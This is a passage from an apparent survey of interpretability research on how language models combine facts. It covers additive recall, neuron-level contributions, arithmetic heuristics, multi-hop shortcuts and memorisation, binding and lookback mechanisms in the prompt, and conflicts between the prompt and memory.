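- Mixed heads read from both places and do both jobs.
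- MLP layers at the last position also promote many words of the requested kind, without favouring the correct one.

The split in the actual results is less clean than in the Colosseum table. Some subject heads promote the correct attribute well above the subject's other attributes, and which tokens they attend to sometimes depends on the relation. Mixed heads often favour the correct answer even in what they read from the relation's tokens, because information about the subject has already spread to those tokens. So the final answer is a sum, but some of the contributions to it already reflect both the subject and the relation.

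The study also explains why earlier work overlooked the relation's contribution. Researchers often measure a component's importance by its effect on the difference between two candidates' scores. In the table, the relation-driven scores of Italy and Japan are both 4, so they cancel out in the difference, and the subject-driven components appear to be solely responsible for the answer. A well-known study of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" compared the scores of "Mary" and "John" in this way. It explained how the model chooses between the names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

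The researchers speculate that models work this way because each step of composition uses up layers, so combining several shallow circuits is easier than building one deep one. Partly wrong contributions also do little harm. For example, Rome has a score of 5 in the table but gets a probability of only 4%.

The evidence is limited. The researchers wrote their small set of prompts by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. They looked only briefly at other models, though they found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia models of other sizes.

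### Facts spread over many neurons

More recent work breaks the sum down further, into individual neurons. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026), so an MLP layer's contribution is a sum over thousands of neurons. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons one by one because the same neuron often responds to unrelated things.

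In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention any link between the two topics. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which makes it easier to treat contributions from different layers as terms in one sum.

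They then examined factual recall by switching neurons off. The model usually got a fact wrong only after they changed many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They concluded that models recall facts through several readable paths.

Removing one neuron does little damage whether support for a fact is additive or redundant. Support is additive if each path is too weak to produce the answer alone, and redundant if any one of several paths would be enough. Hochman and colleagues found something closer to redundancy, since the models they tested had several equivalent paths to the same fact. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to remove all but one path and check whether the model still gives the answer.

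The sum may have few terms that matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that runs only some of its MLP units for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those units on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the rest. But in October 2026, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported a concern from Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the additive account. He said that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because it could play a different role in combination with other neurons. That concern applies to additive recall, where the answer depends on the combination.

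### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is the clearest case of models building answers from partial contributions, because researchers can test a component on every pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024, mainly Llama 3 8B, to find out whether the models had learned a general procedure, like the column subtraction taught in schools, or had memorised answers. Their running example is "226 – 68 =", where each number, including the answer, is a single token.

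They used activation patching to find the components that mattered. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and upper layers work out the answer. To check that they had found the whole circuit, they replaced every other component's output with its average over many arithmetic prompts. They then calculated

F = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(full model) − S(nothing)),

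where S is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, and "nothing" means that every component is replaced by its average. The result was 0.96, so the circuit accounted for nearly all of the model's performance by this measure. They used only problems that the model already solved, so the figure doesn't show how the model fails.

Within these MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers. Many of them followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range, which include the right answer, 158, and about 30 others. Suppose a second, hypothetical neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third, also hypothetical, raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only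 158 satisfies the third.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator as following at least one recognisable rule. A neuron counted as following a rule only if its activity overlapped enough with the problems the rule applies to. The heuristics appeared early in training and already explained most of the model's arithmetic at that point, so they don't seem to be left over from an earlier method that a proper algorithm later replaced.

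This result extends the additive account beyond factual recall, but it also shows that the account is incomplete, because individual neurons do some of the combining before the model adds up the support for 158 at the end. The neurons that directly raise the scores of possible answers respond to both numbers in the problem. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 needs both because 226 alone doesn't determine whether 226 – 68 falls in that range. Other neurons respond to just one of the numbers, but many of these write information for later layers to use instead of promoting an answer.

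### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey and colleagues found a more organised version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied the problem 36 + 59 with an attribution graph and plotted when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The model works along two paths at once:

- The rough path estimates the size of the answer. Its features represent adding something near 36 to something near 60, and these activate a feature for a sum near 92.
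- The last-digit path uses features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, as if the model had looked up 6 + 9 in a table.

Together, the two paths give 95. The rough path's estimate of 92 is off by 3, but this doesn't matter because the nearest other numbers ending in 5, 85 and 105, are further from 92. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its written explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the 1, but they found no sign of this in the graph.

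The model uses the same last-digit features in very different settings. One of them was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the publication year. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with features for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model hasn't just memorised each sum. Suppressing the 6 + 9 features had only a weak direct effect on the output. Most of their influence passed through later features for the sum, so the last-digit path is a short chain, and the model adds independent contributions where this chain meets the rough path.

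### When both numbers are there but not their sum

Some questions require a model to recall two numbers and add them, for example the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The two recalls are independent, as the additive account supposes. But if one recall raises the score of "74" and the other raises the score of "6", adding their effects together favours "74" and "6", not "80". The model needs a further step to compute the sum.

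In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested such questions on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with extra token positions before the answer. DeepSeek V3 got 24% right and Kimi K2 got 36%. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and extra position, and checked how often the highest-scoring number was one of the two recalled numbers or their sum.

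When the models answered correctly, one number appeared most strongly at the earliest extra positions and the other at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the models answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared, but their sum did not. The researchers conclude that the models had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them.

Both recalled numbers remained readable when the model answered wrongly, which suggests that better recall alone wouldn't fix many of these errors. The results are averaged over many questions, though, so recall may still have failed on some. This finding is more informative than the missing sum, which is unsurprising because a model about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to rank the right one first.

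The researchers also tested whether the models used this information by copying the internal data at the extra positions from one question's run into another's. This made the first question's answer more likely. Most of the effect remained when they copied only the positions where one of the two numbers was readable, and the other positions had almost no effect. Without any extra positions, the sum was still clearly readable in correct answers, but the two numbers were only weakly readable and hard to separate. The extra positions may therefore be part of the reason the models showed a clear sequence of two recalls followed by a sum.

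### Can addition explain a true chain?

In a true chain, the model can't look up the second fact until it has the result of the first. Addition can sometimes give the right answer without that intermediate result. If "Dallas" and "capital" each raise the score of "Austin" directly, the model doesn't need to identify Texas first.

Addition works only if Dallas itself is linked to Austin. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the song title would have to raise the score of Lula, the name of Stevie Wonder's mother, without going through Wonder. The model would need a separate link from each of his songs to his mother and to every other fact about him. Chaining takes less storage because the model can store each fact about Wonder once and use it for all his songs.

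There are also questions that strictly independent contributions can't answer, however many links the model stores. The season after spring is summer and the season before spring is winter, while the season after autumn is winter and the season before autumn is summer. Suppose that each word in the question changes the lead of "summer" over "winter" by a fixed amount, whatever the other words are. Call these amounts s for "spring", a for "autumn", f for "after" and b for "before". The right answers require

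s + f > 0 and a + b > 0, but s + b < 0 and a + f < 0.

Adding the first pair gives s + a + f + b > 0, and adding the second pair gives s + a + f + b < 0. They can't both be true, so some component has to respond to the season and the direction together, even though this question needs only one lookup.

The additive account doesn't require the recalls to be completely independent. *Summing Up the Facts* includes mixed heads and allows the relation to affect where a subject head attends. This answers the objection about seasons but weakens the claim. If some components have already combined the subject with the relation, the final addition may be the easier step.

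A more promising reply is that the model combines chaining and addition, first finding the intermediate fact and then using addition to complete the second hop. The experiments on the Dallas question fit this well. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "say a capital", the model gave words that weren't capitals, as expected if it had lost only one of two sources of support. Arora and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama, which often named the state instead. But in the swap of Texas for California, the support that decided the answer came from the intermediate state, not directly from the city.

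Some arithmetic also seems to need an intermediate result. In the earlier example, (4 + 5) * 3, separate support for 4, 5 and 3 would not obviously favour 27. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in chained equations, where each value depends on the one before. Without extra positions, DeepSeek V3 formed the earlier values in lower layers than those where it formed the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues tested an additive explanation in a study of rhyming poetry. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". They expected features for the rhyme and the meaning to both raise the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line. Instead, the model had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote the first word of the new line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the researchers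 changed them at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have combined rhyme and meaning only at the end, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned word.

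## The view that many combined answers are memorised

Sceptics object that a model often doesn't need to chain facts or add up separate recalls to reach an answer. If its training text mentioned Dallas and Austin together often enough, it could store "Austin" as the answer to the Dallas question, just as it stores a single fact. A correct answer would then be no evidence that the model combined anything. Storing every combined answer would take far more room than chaining, but a model needs to store only the pairs that its training text keeps repeating.

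### Right answers without combining facts

In many of the multi-hop questions that researchers use, the first entity and the answer appear together in text. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 questions with two to four hops and searched Wikipedia for passages that mention both. They found at least one for more than two thirds of the questions. One question asks for the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, so a model could learn to connect them without knowing who the CEO is. Another asks for the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country. The expected answer was Donald Trump, and the two names never appeared together.

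A model can also guess an answer from part of the question. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so a model could answer correctly without using the information about Johansson.

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) raises the subtler possibility that the model merges the two relations into one. The language of a person's hometown is usually their mother tongue, so a model may have stored it as a single fact about the person.

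Shortcuts are hard to keep out of a test. *REALHOP* (2026) examines questions whose answers depend on several documents, and notes that a model may find a shorter path the designers overlooked. It measures how much success depends on having the evidence for every intended step. Even tests built to make shortcuts difficult averaged only 43.5% to 48.9% on this measure.

### Taking the shortcuts out

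Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset, which they published in 2025, to find out how well models combine facts once the shortcuts are gone. They constructed it in several steps:

1. They selected relations and facts that leave little room for guessing, and joined them into 17 kinds of two-hop question.
2. They dropped every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. Companies rarely publish their training data, so this step can only estimate what a model has seen.
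3. They removed questions that a model might get right by giving a frequent answer, or by exploiting a partial match, as it could if the name of a university contained the name of its city.

This left 7,232 pairs of queries, each linking a two-hop question to the single-hop questions it combines. The researchers tested 41 models and scored them by latent composability, which counts only the two-hop questions for which a model knows both underlying facts. The invented results below show how the filter can change this score.

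| Question | First entity and answer together in training text? | First fact | Second fact | Two-hop answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | right | right | right |
| B | no | right | right | right |
| C | no | right | right | wrong |
| D | no | right | right | wrong |
| E | no | right | right | wrong |
| F | no | right | wrong | right |
| G | yes | right | right | right |

The model answers four of the seven two-hop questions correctly. Question F doesn't count towards latent composability because the model can't recall the second fact, so its correct answer was probably a guess. The model gets three of the other six right, so its latent composability is 50%. Without A and G, whose answers it may have memorised, it gets one of four right, or 25%.

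On the real dataset, the best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. This may be because training text contains many facts about each country, such as its capital and anthem, while people seldom write about a year itself. The models did much better with a chain of thought, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the failures.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity inside the models and found it more often on the kinds of question where latent composability was higher. Pan and colleagues describe a similar contrast in work with Patchscopes, where models represented the bridge when they reasoned but not on questions prone to shortcuts. They add that performance fell by nearly a factor of three without the direct shortcuts. These findings are indirect evidence that models use two-step reasoning when they answer filtered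 questions correctly.

### Newer models

Results from 2026 make it harder to argue that models can only memorise. The dataset behind *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* combines facts that have little to do with each other. For example, Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few texts are likely to link Tesla with radon. Each question template has so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. The dataset also avoids phrases such as "17th US president", which work almost like a name and would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

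On these questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and Claude Opus 4 scored 31%, while the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7%. Many of the bridges are numbers, so the newer models seem able to use bridges other than countries. Their scores depend partly on meaningless extra tokens, a count from 1 to 300, placed before the answer. Without these tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and Claude Opus 4 scored 17%. Gemini 3 Pro may also have used hidden reasoning, because its developer doesn't let users switch reasoning off. The post estimates a little under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the results.

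Models still do much worse when they can't reason in writing first. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately, but it got 96.8% of the whole dataset right when it could reason first, and 99.7% of the single facts.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they knew every fact they needed. The drop fits either view, because a longer chain needs more steps inside the model and its two ends are also less likely to appear together in training text.

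### Looking for shortcuts inside the model

Ju and colleagues looked for direct links between first and last entities in two older models, GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. To find the MLP neurons behind an answer, they raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w in m = 20 steps, and added up how strongly the probability P of the right answer responded:

importance = (w/m) Σ ∂P/∂w, evaluated at activations w/m, 2w/m, …, w.

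They then compared the important neurons for a multi-hop question with those for its single-hop questions. If the model reasons step by step, the two sets should overlap. In GPT-J, the overlap was 3.4% when the first entity and the answer had appeared together at most ten times, and 2.9% when they had appeared together more often. The difference is in the direction the sceptics predict, but it is tiny. The overlap stayed below 4% even when the model wrote out its steps, so the measure is weak evidence of how the model reached any particular answer.

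Editing a model's stored facts gives clearer evidence. If researchers change the stored host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, the model should now name Europe as the host continent. But if it has a direct link from the Games to Asia, it may keep answering "Asia". Ju and colleagues attributed a failure to a shortcut when the model got every edited single fact right but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. This happened for at least one of three wordings in 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method. Cases that failed in all three wordings tended to involve entities that appeared together more often.

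Some of these failures could also occur because a model can often retrieve the same fact along more than one path, as Hochman and colleagues found. An edit may change the path that a direct question uses but leave another intact. A model that takes the intact path would still chain the two facts, but with the old version of the edited fact. Other wrong answers were also more common than the old answer in every condition. In one example from *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, researchers edited a model to give China as the fashion designer Thierry Mugler's home country, and the model then gave "China" as his home country's official currency.

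Finally, Ju and colleagues set the important neurons for multi-hop questions to zero, using questions whose first entity and answer had appeared together more than ten times. The share of cases with the old answer fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in LLaMA-2 and by less than 4 in GPT-J. These neurons evidently helped to produce the old answers, but removing them seldom led the model to the new ones, since the success rate never rose by more than 3 points and once fell slightly. Some of the neurons may promote a word such as "Asia" whether the model reached it through a shortcut or a chain.

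*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) estimates how often models take shortcuts by checking which facts they recall. Mistral-7B relied on shortcuts for over 44% of the questions that it answered correctly without written steps. In most shortcut cases, the models recalled the second fact but not the first. The share of shortcuts fell almost to zero when the prompt included worked examples of written reasoning. This estimate of 44% may be too high, because a model can use a fact in ways that researchers can't detect.

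### Answers that survive without the first hop

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* reports that GPT-2 and the small model TinyLLaMA could still answer correctly when the researchers deleted the words for the first hop. In this kind of test, "The official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler is" would become "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is", which makes little sense as a question.

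*Layer-Order Inversion* cites this finding as a challenge to the idea that models work through the hops in strict order. However, the researchers deleted words only from the prompt, so the model still stored the fact that Mugler was French. Early layers add related information to a name regardless of the question, so "Mugler" alone may activate "France", which the model can then use to find the currency. The result shows that a model may not need to read the first relation, but it doesn't show that the model skips the bridge entity.

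The same study also found signs that the models answer two-hop questions by reusing the components that recall single facts. It identified circuits, the parts of a model that are enough to produce a given answer. The circuits for two-hop questions contained 83% of the components used for the first fact and 70% of those used for the second. This much reuse would be less expected if the models had stored the combined answers separately. The paper illustrates the deletion effect with a single case, and reports that the effect was much weaker in a model that had gone through alignment training.

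### Arithmetic that works only in a familiar form

A shortcut can also be a rule that happens to work on most problems. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch to find c in problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b". They kept the numbers small by using arithmetic modulo 23, in which 23 counts as 0, and excluded test problems whose early steps matched those in training.

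When the training problems always listed the equations in the order of calculation, the model learned to solve them step by step. It solved every problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though its training data included none that long. Activation patching showed that each step built on the previous result. When the researchers prevented the model from attending to earlier equations, it failed completely.

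Lin and colleagues then trained the model on the same problems with the equations shuffled. It solved only about 40% of five-step problems. It seemed to combine the numbers directly instead of calculating each variable in turn. For the problem above, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct answer, 9. This method fails if the second equation is b = 10 − a, because the minus sign then applies to every number used to calculate a. On five-step problems with the equations in order, accuracy was 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did.

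Pan and colleagues summarise this result as a collapse when the order of the premises is randomised. The result depended on the order during training. Once a model had trained on shuffled problems, the order of the equations in a test made little difference.

Larger models had similar trouble. Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as more equations subtracted a variable. The model did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions than on three-step problems with two of them, so the number of steps can't be the main difficulty. The researchers didn't examine the internals of these four models, which are now old.

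### Shortcuts alongside reasoning

Evidence that a model used a shortcut doesn't rule out that it also reasoned on the same prompt, as the Dallas graph showed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats some of the features Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 as a lookup-table shortcut. Those features estimated the size of the sum, but the model combined them with features that calculate.

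Removing questions because their entities appear together may therefore discard some that the model answers by reasoning. Such a filter would remove the Dallas question, yet when Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model, the answer changed to Sacramento. A high score on the filtered questions is good evidence of reasoning, but removing a question doesn't show that the model memorised its answer.

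Filtering may also leave harder facts in the dataset, since entities that rarely appear together are often obscure. The effect of familiarity seems to vary between models. On a subset of better-known facts from the Tesla dataset, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by teaching a model invented facts, as in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). Even then, memorisation can take more than one form. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) points out that a model may learn a second hop that works only for entities that served as bridges in its training examples. Such a model could answer new questions about those entities without having learned to combine facts in general.

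## How facts stated in the prompt are matched and joined

A model can't rely on memorised answers when a prompt states facts that no training text contains. In the prompt "Ann holds the key, Bob holds the cup and Carla holds the map. Bob holds the", any of the three objects would make a sensible sentence, so the right answer depends on binding, which here means linking each person to the object they hold. The model must do this in its activations, because its weights don't change while it processes the prompt.

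Accounts of how models match and join facts stated in the prompt have changed since 2023, largely because early experiments used two or three pairs and later ones used long lists.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches the same abstract tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. In the example, "Ann" and "key" would get tag 1, "Bob" and "cup" tag 2, and "Carla" and "map" tag 3. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the object with Bob's tag. On this account, each tag is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word itself:

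vector at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b(2), vector at "cup" = g(cup) + d(2).

Here f and g represent the person and the object, while b(2) and d(2) are the two halves of tag 2.

If this is right, researchers should be able to swap the tags without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA 30B, with prompts in which two people live in the capitals of two countries. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, which cancelled out the particular names and countries. They added this difference to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the people's tags as well made the pairs match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

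The researchers also altered the model's position signals so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model doesn't simply pair each name with the nearest country. The tags may still record order, since the model could mark Bob as second when it first reads his name, and changing the name's apparent position afterwards wouldn't erase that mark.

Tags from one task often worked in another. On prompts with three pairs, accuracy on the capitals task was 80% with tags estimated from sentences about people's favourite foods, 88% with the task's own tags, and 30% with no tags.

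The account failed on a multiple-choice task. The prompt listed two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before giving a film review to classify. If the model used tags, the vector for "Negative" would hold only the word and its tag, whichever letter came before it. But when Feng and Steinhardt copied the vectors for the last two tokens of each option from a prompt with the letters exchanged, the model switched almost completely to the new letters, so it had stored the letter directly with the option.

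If the prompt states several facts about each person, one tag per person isn't enough. When Bob holds the cup and wears the hat, for example, the model must also separate holding from wearing. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid of cells inside the model, each standing for a combination of entity number and relation number. When the researchers moved a vector along two directions from one cell to another, the model's answer changed to the new cell's attribute.

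### Storing a reference and following it later

Tags alone don't explain how the word "cup" reaches the end of the prompt. A model processes the list before it receives the question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that the model stores references it can follow once the question arrives.

In a lookback, the model copies a reference to two places. One copy, called the address, is stored beside information that may be needed later, called the payload. The other copy, called the pointer, goes to the later position where the payload is needed. An attention head at that position matches the pointer with the address and copies the payload there.

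Answering the question about Bob would take two lookbacks. At "cup", the model has stored the address "second person" and the payload "second object". In the first lookback, the mention of Bob in the question supplies the pointer "second person", which retrieves "second object". In the second, "second object" serves as the pointer and retrieves the word "cup".

Prakash and colleagues tested the second of these steps in Llama 3 70B, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first drink was beer, the second was coffee, and the right answer was coffee. Another story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the vector at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model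 answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The vector evidently carried a reference to the first drink, which the model then used to retrieve "beer" from the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector held the word itself.

They found a similar pattern when a story said whether one character could see the other's actions. Changing the vectors for that sentence altered the answer only at layers 10 to 23, and changing the vectors for the question altered it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both sets of vectors were changed. This would be expected from a lookback, because a new pointer doesn't work if the address still has its old value.

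Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, each with only two characters. With so few characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieves about a character whom another character can see. The stories also don't show whether references based on order still work in long lists.

### Long lists

*Mixing Mechanisms* tested this on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups. It distinguishes three kinds of pointer that could lead from a question about Bob to "cup". A positional pointer refers to the second group, a lexical pointer refers to whatever goes with Bob, and a reflexive pointer refers directly to "cup".

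To separate them, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which each pointer leads to a different answer, which requires a fourth person. Suppose that in the first prompt Ann has the key, Bob the cup, Carla the map and Dan the pen, and the question is what Dan has. In the second, Bob has the key, Ann the map, Carla the cup and Dan the pen, and the question is what Ann has. The researchers copy the vector at the last position of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer.

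| Pointer in the copied vector | What it refers to | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | cup |
| Lexical | The group with Ann | key |
| Reflexive | The map | map |
| None | Nothing | pen |

When Gemma 2 2B was given 20 groups, the positional pointer almost entirely determined the answer if it referred to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model had only a rough record of order. The lexical and reflexive pointers were much more precise and helped correct for this.

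Whether the lexical or the reflexive pointer mattered more depended on word order. For "What does Bob hold?", the model relied mainly on the lexical pointer. "Who holds the cup?" is harder because "Bob" comes before "cup" in the list. Attention only reaches backwards, so the model can't store "cup" at the position of "Bob". Instead, it stores a reflexive pointer to "Bob" at the position of "cup" and retrieves it when the question mentions the cup.

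Experiments that blocked attention supported this explanation. On questions that depended on reflexive pointers, accuracy fell to 6% when the word in the question could not attend to its earlier mention. On questions where a lexical pointer was enough, accuracy stayed at 90% even when that word could not attend to any of the people or objects in the list.

To test whether the reflexive pointer was the answer itself, the researchers made the answer to the second prompt a word that didn't appear in the first. Copying the vector from the usual layer no longer produced that answer, but copying it from the next layer did. The earlier vector must therefore have held a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in the first prompt.

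The paper combines the three pointers in a simple model of the score for the answer in group i:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r].

The positional, lexical and reflexive pointers refer to groups p, l and r. N is a bell curve centred on p, and the curve is wider when p is in the middle of the list. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w₂ and w₃ also vary along the list. This formula matched Gemma's probabilities with a similarity of about 95%, compared with 44% for a model that used only an exact position. A blurred position alone reached 69% to 84%, depending on which member of the group the question asked for, so much of the improvement came from the blurring.

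The researchers also put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical pointer was weaker, and the positional one was nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

Later work looks for these signals in the vectors that attention heads compare. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds order and lexical identity in separate parts of these vectors, and alters each part to test its effect.

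### Chains stated in the prompt

Suppose the prompt adds that the key came from Paris, the cup from Delhi and the map from Lima, and then asks where the thing Bob holds came from. This is a two-hop question with "cup" as the bridge entity, but the prompt states both facts needed to answer it. The facts about Ann, Carla and their objects are distractions.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, tested Llama 2 7B on such questions with invented names. The model did well with a single chain, but adding one distracting chain halved the probability of the right answer. The wrong chain's ending became about as likely as the right one, as if the model were guessing between them. Pan and colleagues count this among models' shortcuts.

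To find out how such guessing works, the researchers trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five chains of arbitrary symbols. In the first 400 or so training steps, it learned to pick an ending at random. In the example, it would do this by adding support for the second word in each fact and subtracting support for the first. "Cup" is second in "Bob holds the cup" and first in "the cup came from Delhi", so its support cancels out. "Paris", "Delhi" and "Lima" keep their support, and the model would pick among them at random because nothing connects Delhi with Bob.

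After about 800 steps, the model abruptly began to get nearly every answer right. It had learned a lookup that uses one layer for each step:

1. In the first layer, the second word in each fact receives a copy of the first, so "cup" carries "Bob" and "Delhi" carries "cup".
2. In the second layer, the "Bob" in the question finds the word that carries "Bob" and retrieves "cup".
3. In the third layer, it uses "cup" to find the word that carries "cup" and retrieves "Delhi".

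Skipping the MLP layers made almost no difference, as expected when the model has no facts to recall from its weights. The researchers also built a three-parameter model that could learn the lookup but not the guessing. This model skipped the early phase of slow improvement but still showed the sudden jump, which supports their view that the jump happens when the lookup forms.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. The model then answered correctly with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. A sequential lookup would generalise in this way, but this evidence comes from the model's answers, not its internal activity. The small transformer is also a very simplified case, in which the first fact in a chain always came before the second. Pan and colleagues describe a different procedure in another small transformer, which found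 paths through trees by working backwards, climbing one level of the tree per layer of the model.

Some chains combine stated facts with remembered ones. In one of Feng and Steinhardt's tests, the prompt said that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and that the person living in Paris likes tan, then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. The model had to remember that Paris is the capital of France. LLaMA 65B answered 73% to 79% of such questions correctly, but only 24% to 28% after the researchers exchanged the tags of either the people or the countries. The model therefore used the tags in further reasoning, not only to retrieve a word from the list.

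### When the prompt contradicts memory

If a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, a model can answer from the prompt or from memory, and it often follows the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites one experiment in which models followed fluent false statements 96% of the time, and another in which an unrelated passage made models abandon a correct remembered answer in over 60% of cases. The paper attributes this behavior to attention heads that fail to retain information from the prompt and MLPs that overwrite that information with remembered facts, but these faults would more naturally explain why a model ignores a prompt.

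Early studies, reviewed in *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), looked for separate attention heads for the two sources. In 2023, Yu and colleagues used false statements about capital cities to trace the choice between copying and recall to particular heads. In 2024, Jin and colleagues shifted the balance towards one source or the other by removing selected heads. Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between the sources and found a single direction in one layer that controls how much the model relies on the prompt.

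According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that attention heads that draw on the prompt and those that draw on the model's memory can exchange roles when the degree of conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly. Altering one head is therefore an unreliable way to control the answer, and the effects of altering several heads don't simply add up.

A model does not necessarily use what its heads attend to. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) examined a head in Llama 3 8B that normally picks out the answer in a passage. The head still attended to the passage's answer when the model answered from memory.

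Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that the prompt can also weaken recall at its source. They studied models that accept both images and text, and measured the preference for memory as

M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(stated answer).

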